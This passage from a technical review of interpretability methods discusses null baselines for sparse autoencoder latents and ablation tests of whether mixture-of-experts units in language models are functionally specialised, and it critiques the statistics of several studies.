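| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match trained SAEs, citing 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These figures come from two different baselines, the frozen decoder and the soft-frozen decoder, and neither matches the trained SAE on both measures. In 60 comparisons of probing and editing across three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 41. The other 19 do not show that the baselines are equal to the trained SAE, because each comparison had only three runs per side.

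The editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE collapsed, explaining none of the variance and reaching a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5. It still scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Similar editing scores on that model are therefore weak evidence that random and trained SAEs are equally good.

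It is also debatable whether the soft-frozen decoder counts as random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that one of its directions has practically no chance of reaching a given feature exactly. But a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that point, far more than a random direction would have. The encoder is also free to learn. Tightening the limit to 0.95 gives better evidence for their argument than the original version, because it reduces the possible similarity to about 0.31 and the editing score fell only to 0.681.

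The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for claims about selectivity, because training does not choose what its latents respond to. About 30 per cent of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. This fits the earlier finding that random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as its neurons. The frozen encoder's probing score of 0.638 is also well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores to the size of the dictionary, because among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. In the two-class example at the start of this section, the best of 73,728 random units would separate the class averages about four times as widely as a typical one. That unit would match the classes by luck rather than through training, but it would still separate them on new data.

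Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) addresses the same concern by examining how much benchmark scores vary between seeds, whether they track known features, and whether they distinguish stages of training.

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports that random latents were not good enough for matching symbols across sources such as knowledge graphs and mathematics libraries. The researchers replaced the SAE's encoder with a random one of the same width (131,072 latents) and chose a single cutoff that kept the average number of active latents per token nearly the same. They concluded that sparsity and extra weight for rare latents could not explain the SAE's performance without learned latents.

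The random encoder's usage was also very uneven. It switched on a mean of 122.6 latents per token but a median of only 50, and 11 per cent of its latents never came on in the sample. Random weights and a single cutoff can therefore produce an unequal histogram with many dead latents. The single cutoff also makes the comparison less clean, because the trained SAE had a separate cutoff for each latent. Giving the random encoder separate cutoffs would show how much of its disadvantage came from using only one.

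### Experts assigned by a fixed hash

For experts, the equivalent of a random encoder is a router that never learns. *Hash Layers for Large Sparse Models* (Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2021) replaced the router with a hash, a fixed rule that assigns each token in the vocabulary to an expert. The experts were trained as usual. These models performed as well as or better than models with the learned routers of the time, and they needed no load-balancing loss. Random and load-balanced hashes worked best, ahead of those that grouped tokens by learned clusters.

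If a model's assignment of tokens to experts is fixed before training, every expert has a stable set of tokens that no learned router picked. In a layer with 64 equally used experts and one expert per token, each token has a lift of 64 for its expert, the highest possible value. The mutual information between token and expert also reaches its maximum, the entropy of expert usage. Since routing can be stable without being learned, the early stability of OLMoE's routing is not by itself evidence that its router found a good division.

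A hash can even make an expert appear to specialise in a subject. Suppose the word "court" makes up 1 per cent of the tokens in legal text and almost none elsewhere, and the hash assigns it to expert 12. The expert's other words together make up 1.56 per cent of tokens in every subject, the average share for one of 64 experts. Expert 12 then receives 2.56 per cent of the tokens in legal text, about 1.6 times its share elsewhere. It would appear to specialise in law on a chart of usage by subject, but the difference would come entirely from one word.

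These experts may still be functionally specialised. Expert 12 is the only one that trains on "court", so removing it would probably harm the model's handling of that word. But since a hash can produce a stable, selective division, finding one doesn't establish that the network discovered it. The hash's success was measured against the routers of 2021, however, so it doesn't show that later learned routers add nothing.

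### Synthetic copies of latents

Another method compares each latent with an artificial copy of itself. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used this *knockoff* method to find latents related to sentiment. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, through Pythia-70M and an SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 3, then kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation because the method needs more sentences than latents.

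The copies must satisfy two conditions. Swapping any latent with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all latents and copies unchanged, and the copies must carry no information about the labels beyond what the original latents carry. If X is the table of activations after subtracting each latent's mean, with a row for each sentence, and Σ is the covariance between latents, the copies are

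X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹S) + noise

where S is a diagonal matrix and the noise has covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S. Each copy then has the same variance as its original and the same covariance with every other latent. Only its covariance with its own original is lower, by an amount set by S. Making the copies does not involve the labels.

Enkhbayar then trained one classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. For latent j, the test statistic compares the weight on the original, β, with the weight on the copy, β̃:

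Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

If a latent has nothing to add about sentiment, its copy is as likely to win as the original, so Wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive values are due to chance. The method chooses the smallest cutoff t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and keeps the latents with W of at least t. The *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the latents kept, is then at most q. Enkhbayar set q to 0.1, and 129 of the 512 latents survived, or 25 per cent. By the formula, at most 11 copies can have beaten their originals by the same margin.

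Usage was a poor guide to which latents mattered most. The latent with the highest W was on for 74 per cent of inputs, while the one with the third-highest W was on for only 5 per cent.

The paper's conclusion that the other 75 per cent carry no task-relevant signal does not follow, because the method limits false discoveries but not missed ones. The method also tests whether a latent adds information beyond the other latents, so two near-duplicates that both track sentiment perfectly might both fail. Enkhbayar describes latents with strongly negative W as misleading, but the method relies on chance producing such values.

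The guarantee depends on the copies having the right distribution. Enkhbayar's formula suits Gaussian data, but SAE latents are never negative and most are usually zero. A Gaussian copy matches their means and covariances but not the shape of their distribution, so the actual false discovery rate could exceed 10 per cent. Running the method on shuffled sentiment labels would be a useful check, since it should then keep almost no latents.

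Even a perfect knockoff test would not show that the language model had learned about sentiment. In a randomly initialised Pythia, a latent for the token "awful" would help to predict negative reviews, so it could correctly pass the test.

### Choosing a null for the claim

A null model should remove the thing the researcher claims to have found and keep everything else as similar as possible.

| Claim | Suitable null | What it leaves untested |
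|---|---|---|
| A unit's usage is associated with a class | Shuffle the labels, keeping whole documents together | Whether the association comes from training |
| Training the network produced the selectivity | The same network with random weights | Whether the network depends on the unit |
| Training the SAE produced the selectivity | A frozen random encoder on the same trained network | Whether the network itself had to be trained |
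| The router learned a useful division | A fixed random assignment of tokens, with the experts trained as usual | What each expert does with its tokens |
| A latent adds information about a label beyond other latents | Synthetic copies | Whether the network learned or uses that information |

Claims about the number of clusters need their own baseline, such as the result of clustering data that has no groups. Claims about damage from ablation also need one, such as the damage from ablating random sets of experts.

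A result can far exceed a null that doesn't test the effect of training. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether the effect of ablating a latent in one SAE carries over to its match in another. In three settings, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs passed, while none of 4,608 pairs passed after the researchers permuted the matches. This is strong evidence that the matching is better than random. But the paper points out that this comparison does not isolate any effect of learning in the decoders, because both SAEs remain fully trained under the permutation.

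Random dictionaries are better suited to that question. They also correct for chance, since the best of many random matches has a similarity above zero. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports every stability score against this random baseline. When computation was limited, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between sparse autoencoders was still within 1.5 per cent of the baseline.

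The null should also match the real units' usage. Busier units have a lower maximum lift, so a random network with busier units would look less selective for that reason alone. For experts, researchers can reassign tokens at random while keeping each expert's share of the text the same. For latents, they can set each random latent's cutoff so that its usage matches a trained latent's.

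## Does removing a unit damage only what it seems to specialise in?

A comparison with an untrained network can show that training made a unit selective, but the trained network may still not depend on that unit. Ablation tests whether it does. To support a claim of functional specialisation, removing the unit must harm performance on its supposed speciality much more than performance on everything else, and more than removing a random unit of the same kind would.

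Suppose that switching off 16 experts that seem to specialise in legal text raises a language model's loss on that text by 0.6 nats. If switching off random sets of 16 raises it by 0.5, the chosen experts matter little more than others. If random sets raise it by only 0.1, but switching off the chosen experts also raises the loss on medical text by 0.6, those experts matter in general, and the test gives no evidence that they specialise in law.

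The measured damage also depends on how the unit is removed. Researchers can set a neuron's activation to zero or fix it at its average. For experts, some set the output to zero, so a token that normally gets eight experts gets seven. Others *mask* the expert, lowering its router score so that the router picks the next-highest-scoring expert instead. Unlike zeroing, which measures what the expert contributes, masking measures only what it contributes beyond its replacement.

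### Class-selective units in image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether selective units matter more than others. They used a small network trained on MNIST, an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they found the class with the highest average activation, μ(max), and the average activation over all other classes, μ(rest). The unit's selectivity is

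(μ(max) − μ(rest)) / (μ(max) + μ(rest))

The class selectivity index is 0 if a unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. A unit whose activation averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5.

Morcos and colleagues then set each unit to zero and measured the rise in test loss. On MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Removing selective units from the ImageNet network also did no extra damage. A unit that carries a little information about every class scores low on the selectivity index, so they repeated the analysis with mutual information and got similar results.

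The experiment measured damage across all classes together, which can hide the effect of removing a specialised unit. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so removing a unit that only one class needed could lower overall accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points, even if the network then failed on that class completely. Removing a unit that helped slightly with every class could easily lower overall accuracy more. The experiment shows that selective units do not matter more overall, but it does not test whether removing one harms the class it responds to most.

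*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured the damage class by class, recording the largest fall in accuracy for any single class when each unit was removed. The largest of many falls will be sizeable by chance, so the study made the same measurement for random directions, obtained by rotating the activations. Removing a unit harmed the worst-hit class more than removing a random direction did, but the two reduced overall accuracy by similar amounts. The two studies are compatible, because damage that falls mainly on a few classes barely changes the overall score. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

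Removing one unit at a time may also be too weak a test. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result for single units in 2018, but that selectivity appeared mildly beneficial when they removed many units together.

Leavitt and Morcos, in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), raised a more basic objection. Ablation tests a network that learned to work with the unit present, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. They instead added a term to the training loss that pushed class selectivity down or up. Networks with much less selectivity than usual could classify about as well, and sometimes better, while raising selectivity lowered accuracy. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* reports a follow-up study in which networks with reduced selectivity coped better with corrupted images.

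Class-selective units are therefore not necessary for good classification. A network trained to avoid them can learn another solution. But an ordinary network may still depend on the selective units it has, because it is not retrained after they are removed.

### Large damage on the matching task

In mixture-of-experts language models, Zhou and colleagues removed the neurons that contributed most to each kind of text, which made up 10 per cent of the neurons in every layer's experts. Without the neurons for code, all six models scored 0.4 per cent or less on two programming tests, although four of them had scored above 80 per cent on both. Without the neurons for mathematics, none scored above 1.06 per cent on school arithmetic problems. Removing random neurons instead lowered scores by at most 15.86 points on any test. In 94 of 96 comparisons, targeted removal left a lower score than random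 removal.

In the two exceptions, the score rose. Qwen1.5-MoE scored 14.6 per cent on medical research questions when intact, 35.4 per cent after losing one set of medical neurons, and 46.4 per cent after losing another. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, while the damaged versions mostly answered "yes" or "no". A model that always answered "yes" would have scored 55.2 per cent. The higher scores therefore reflect a change in the model's preferred answer rather than better medical knowledge.

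These results easily meet the first requirement, that the damage be greater than from random removal. However, Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model only on tasks that matched the missing neurons, so the results don't show whether the model could still do other tasks. It may not have been able to, because the sets of neurons overlapped. When they selected the top 6.25 per cent of neurons for each kind of text, between 60 and 72 per cent of a typical set also belonged to at least one other set, although sometimes the other set was for the same subject in a different format. A model that could no longer write coherent text of any kind would also score zero on a programming test.

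### Six families of experts in Command A+

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested both requirements on Cohere's Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. The model runs eight of these experts for each token, alongside one that is always on. The researchers ran labelled text through the model and grouped the 16 experts with the highest lift into a family for each of six categories: Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning. They registered the families and their expected roles before removing any experts, so they could not choose the families that gave the best results.

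They masked one family at a time and measured the damage in every category. A family counted as a module if it passed two tests:

- The damage to its own category exceeded the mean for about ten random sets of 16 experts by more than two standard deviations.
- The worst damage to another category was at most a third of the damage to its own.

The looser version of the rule applies these tests to the measured values. The stricter version uses 95 per cent confidence intervals, taking the low end for the family's own category and the high end for the worst-affected other category. The table gives the rise in loss, in nats per token, on Wikipedia text for the languages and on written solutions for the other categories.

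| Family | Damage to its own category | Threshold from random sets | Worst damage to another category | Looser rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | Fail | Fail |
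| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given | Fail | Fail |

Only the Arabic family passed the stricter rule. Masking it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49. Spanish passed the looser rule by 0.002 nats and code failed it by 0.009, so tiny changes would have altered the count of three. Salomone and colleagues repeated the test on a version of the model with more precise weights. Arabic passed again, with damage of 1.81 nats, but Spanish narrowly failed the looser rule.

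The results also depended on how they measured damage. They measured accuracy on tasks and the model's loss on three kinds of text: problems, written solutions and passages in each language. The Spanish family looked selective on a set of translated passages, but on Wikipedia articles, removing it also harmed Arabic. Masking the code family had no measurable effect on accuracy in a programming test, yet it raised the loss on the text of programming problems by 1.29 nats and on that of mathematical problems by 0.62.

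Mathematics is a less clear failure than the table suggests. Its worst damage to another category was about 22 per cent of the damage to its own, slightly better than the 24 per cent for Arabic. It failed the stricter rule because its effects were small compared with their confidence intervals, so the test did not establish or rule out selectivity. The other evidence against the family is that masking it lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on 25 mathematics questions and by 11 points on 80 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of many subjects. Those drops amount to only about four and nine questions.

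The one-third rule may also be too strict for families with modest effects, because it doesn't subtract the damage from masking a random set of experts. If masking any 16 experts raised the loss on English by 0.3 nats, most of the Chinese family's 0.37 nats would be general damage.

The way the study formed the families may be a more serious problem. It identifies experts only by number (the Arabic and Spanish families share experts 30 and 86) and masks a family at every layer, which suggests that each family is one list of 16 numbers applied to all 32 layers. But expert 30 in one layer is a different network from expert 30 in the next, and the numbering is arbitrary. Using one list for all layers would mix each family's experts with unrelated ones and make the family look less selective. Choosing the 16 experts separately in each layer would be a better test.

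Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic stands out because its script and vocabulary are distinctive, but Chinese has a distinctive script too, and they acknowledge they can't say why Arabic is special. They also caution against generalising from one model. To check that their method could find groups, they recovered the known language experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, although that check compared routing and did not involve ablation.

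They also masked up to 32 of the experts that all categories used most. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell gradually, by at most about 11 percentage points, which does not suggest that the model relies on anything like a Standing Committee. Masking the 16 mathematics experts caused about the same drop, and this test again used only 80 questions.

### Whether busy experts matter more

Developers often shrink mixture-of-experts models by deleting the experts with the lowest usage or the smallest outputs, assuming that these matter least. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested this assumption in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They scored each expert on four measures of its behaviour over a body of text: its usage, the average size of its activations, how much its activations varied, and the average weight the router gave it when active.

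One experiment compared the highest- and lowest-scoring experts among those the router had selected at each of 200 token positions. It set each of the two experts' outputs to zero separately and recorded the change in loss. If a score predicts importance, removing the highest-scoring expert should raise the loss more.

Engmann and colleagues ran 60 tests, one for each combination of four scores, five layers and three models. They required each result to pass a t-test, corrected for the 20 tests per model, and to agree with a second test that makes fewer assumptions about the distribution. No result met both requirements. The effect sizes (the mean difference divided by its standard deviation) were all below 0.23, and their signs varied between layers.

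To check that the method could detect a real effect, the researchers also ranked experts by the weight the router gave them on the token being tested. This ranking predicted the damage in one of 15 tests, in OLMoE's last layer, with an effect size of 0.231. The other scores came close to this in one of their 60 tests, in the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, where the effect size was about 0.22 and the result passed the corrected t-test but not the second test. The researchers say their results don't show that the effects are exactly zero.

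The result also concerns only the average damage per token on which an expert is active. The total damage from deleting an expert is that average multiplied by the expert's usage. If deleting either of two experts does equal damage per active token, but one runs on 30 per cent of tokens and the other on 3 per cent, deleting the first does ten times as much damage overall. Usage could therefore still be a sensible guide to which experts to delete. Since all the text came from Wikipedia, deleting an expert that mattered only for program code would have caused little measured damage.

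Engmann and colleagues offer another reason why experts can often be deleted with little damage. In the five layers they tested among OLMoE's first ten, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average. Removing almost any expert from such a layer therefore looks harmless. In the last layer, removing two raised the loss by 0.155 nats and removing seven by 0.431.

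This may be why the size of a unit's contribution predicted much damage for Zhou and colleagues but little for Engmann and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues removed neurons from every layer at once, so other layers could not compensate. Engmann and colleagues disturbed only one layer at a time.

### Experts for small tasks

The families in Command A+ may have failed because subjects such as code are too broad. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts specialise in small tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. An expert that closed brackets in several kinds of text would specialise in one task, yet removing it would harm the model's performance in both code and mathematics.

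A language model described hundreds of experts in three models, based on the passages in which each expert contributed most to its layer's output. When a language model used these descriptions to predict where the experts would be active, most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, which is good evidence that the experts are coherent.

To test what experts do, Herbst and colleagues wrote new prompts to fit the descriptions of 30 experts in OLMoE. Each prompt had a trigger word, which should activate the expert, and a target word, which the expert should make more likely. In a prompt that ends with "the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". On most of the prompts written for it, an expert was among the eight that added most to the target word's score. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80 per cent of the time.

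They describe this as causal evidence, but they didn't remove any experts. They calculated how much each expert's output added to the target's score, and the model might have chosen the same word without that output. It is also easy for an expert to rank in the top eight, because the 56 experts that OLMoE leaves idle on a token contribute nothing. Any active expert that raises the target's score at all is therefore in the top eight.

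Herbst and colleagues' evidence that experts specialise in small tasks rather than broad subjects has a similar weakness. They sorted the vocabulary into clusters of related words, using from 10 to 5,000 clusters, and measured how far the words each expert promoted differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much greater with 5,000 clusters than with 10. But finer clusters tend to raise this kind of measure, much as extra units raise purity, so an expert that specialises in a broad subject could show the same pattern. They compared each expert with a simulated one that draws its tokens at random, which corrects for small samples but not for this bias. They recommend checking such labels with ablation.

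### When removing a few experts does selective damage

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) blocked single experts in a small model they designed. The model has eight layers of 1,024 experts. Each expert reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction, so it is closer to a single neuron than to an expert in OLMoE. Ternovtsii and Bilak labelled each expert by the words its output promotes.

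Blocking one expert for time lowered the probability of words about time by 33.7 per cent, and blocking one for geography lowered the probability of geographical words by 23.2 per cent. Blocking an expert for numbers, or one for connecting words such as "moreover", had almost no effect, because the router rarely chose those experts on the test prompts. Labelling an expert by what it writes therefore does not show that the model uses that expert where one would expect.

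Blocking random experts had no effect, but that is a weak comparison. The model makes about 12 selections per token from the 1,024 experts in a layer, so a random expert was probably inactive anyway. Blocking another expert that was active on the same prompt would be a fairer test.

*What Gets Activated* identifies driver experts by disturbing router scores and measuring how much the model's predictions change, so these experts have a strong effect on the output by definition. The paper then multiplies the drivers' router scores by a factor such as 0.8. On a test of recognising emotions in dialogue, this lowered accuracy from 60.8 to 51.5 per cent in DeepSeek-MoE and from 51.4 to 44.1 per cent in Mixtral. Doing the same to the domain experts, which the router favours for that kind of text, lowered accuracy to 55.6 per cent in DeepSeek-MoE and 43.1 per cent in Mixtral, so in Mixtral the domain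 experts mattered slightly more than the drivers. These drops show that the models use both kinds of expert for the task. They would show that either kind is specialised for it only if the same change did little harm to other tasks.

The best evidence of selective damage concerns single facts. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B hundreds of factual questions in 12 to 42 languages. The models often answered a question correctly in some languages but not in others. For each question, the researchers looked for experts that received more weight when the answer was right than when it was wrong. They excluded the first and last layers and any experts that were prominent on many questions, which left about 20 experts per question out of some 6,000. They then masked those experts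 and asked the question again.

| Experts masked | Right answers that became wrong, GLM-4.5-Air | Right answers that became wrong, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those found for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| A random set of the same size | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Masking random sets of experts tests the first requirement, and masking the experts for other questions tests the second. Both comparisons favour specialisation by a wide margin, since masking the experts for one fact harmed other facts little more than masking random experts did.

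It is less clear what the experts do. Bandarkar and colleagues averaged the router's weights over the whole exchange, including the model's answer, so some of the experts may handle the words of the correct answer. Masking those experts could stop the model from writing the answer without removing the stored fact. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't establish whether the experts store the fact or help with another step in retrieving it.

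The facts were also unusually fragile, because the method requires questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and incorrectly in others. Masking was much less effective when a model answered correctly in more than 80 per cent of languages. Even among the fragile facts, masking made GLM-4.5-Air answer incorrectly in every language for only 69 of 381 questions.

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, found no reliable effect of this kind when they removed one expert at one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which the model often used for words about religion. The probability of religious words fell by 0.26 percentage points more than when they removed a comparison expert, but the confidence interval for this difference ran from 0.62 points more to 0.04 points less. A similar test with clock times also showed no reliable effect.

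In the same study, Athmaram and colleagues did find effects when they forced tokens onto chosen experts. They recorded which experts the model used most for Chinese words about religion, then pushed the router towards those experts in 16 middle layers while the model continued neutral English prompts. This made English religious words seven times as likely as pushing the router towards random experts did, but their total probability was still below 1 per cent and the model's text hardly changed. Pushing the router towards other experts that were active about as often, or had outputs of similar size, did not reproduce the effect.

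Forcing the model to use an expert shows what that expert can do, but not what the model needs it for. In the main experiments, forcing also gave the chosen expert about 96 per cent of the weight in its layer, compared with 42 per cent for a typical top expert. When the weight was close to typical, religious words were still about 3.5 times as likely as without forcing, but the effect disappeared when the eight experts had equal weight.

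### How ablation can mislead

Redundancy can hide what a unit does. Suppose two experts can each supply the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and one is enough for later layers to produce the answer. Removing both would destroy the answer, but someone who removed them one at a time would see no change and conclude that neither matters. Redundancy like this may be why Athmaram and colleagues found no effect from removing one expert. Testing groups of experts helps, but the 4,096 routed experts in Command A+ form 8.4 million pairs, before counting larger groups.

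Bandarkar and colleagues saw signs of such backup routes. After they masked experts, 3 to 4 per cent of wrong answers became right, more than the roughly 2 per cent that change between ordinary runs. They infer that the model sometimes reaches an answer through other experts when its usual route is blocked. If this also happens on questions the model already answered correctly, masking leaves the answer unchanged, and the masked experts look unimportant even if the model normally uses them.

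Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's role by putting the network in a state that never occurred in training. If a neuron's activation is always between 4 and 6, later layers may rely on a value in that range without using it to tell inputs apart. Setting it to zero could then severely harm the network's performance, even though the neuron carries little information.

Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its mean, though seemingly gentler, did more damage than setting it to zero. This may be because many ReLU units are usually off. If a unit takes the value 10 on a tenth of inputs and zero on the rest, its mean is 1. Setting it to zero leaves its value unchanged on nine tenths of inputs, whereas fixing it at 1 gives it a value it never normally takes. Replacing the activation with the unit's value on another real input avoids this, although the combination with the other units'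 values may still be unusual.

Masking an expert has a similar side effect, because the router sends the expert's tokens to others that would not normally receive them. Random sets of the same size don't fully control for this. Masking an expert with a high lift on Arabic disturbs more Arabic tokens than masking a random expert with the same overall usage, even if every expert would process those tokens equally well in normal use. Some of the gap between 1.80 and 0.64 nats for the Arabic family could come from this difference. Researchers could measure its effect by randomly blocking as many expert selections on Arabic text as masking the family blocks.
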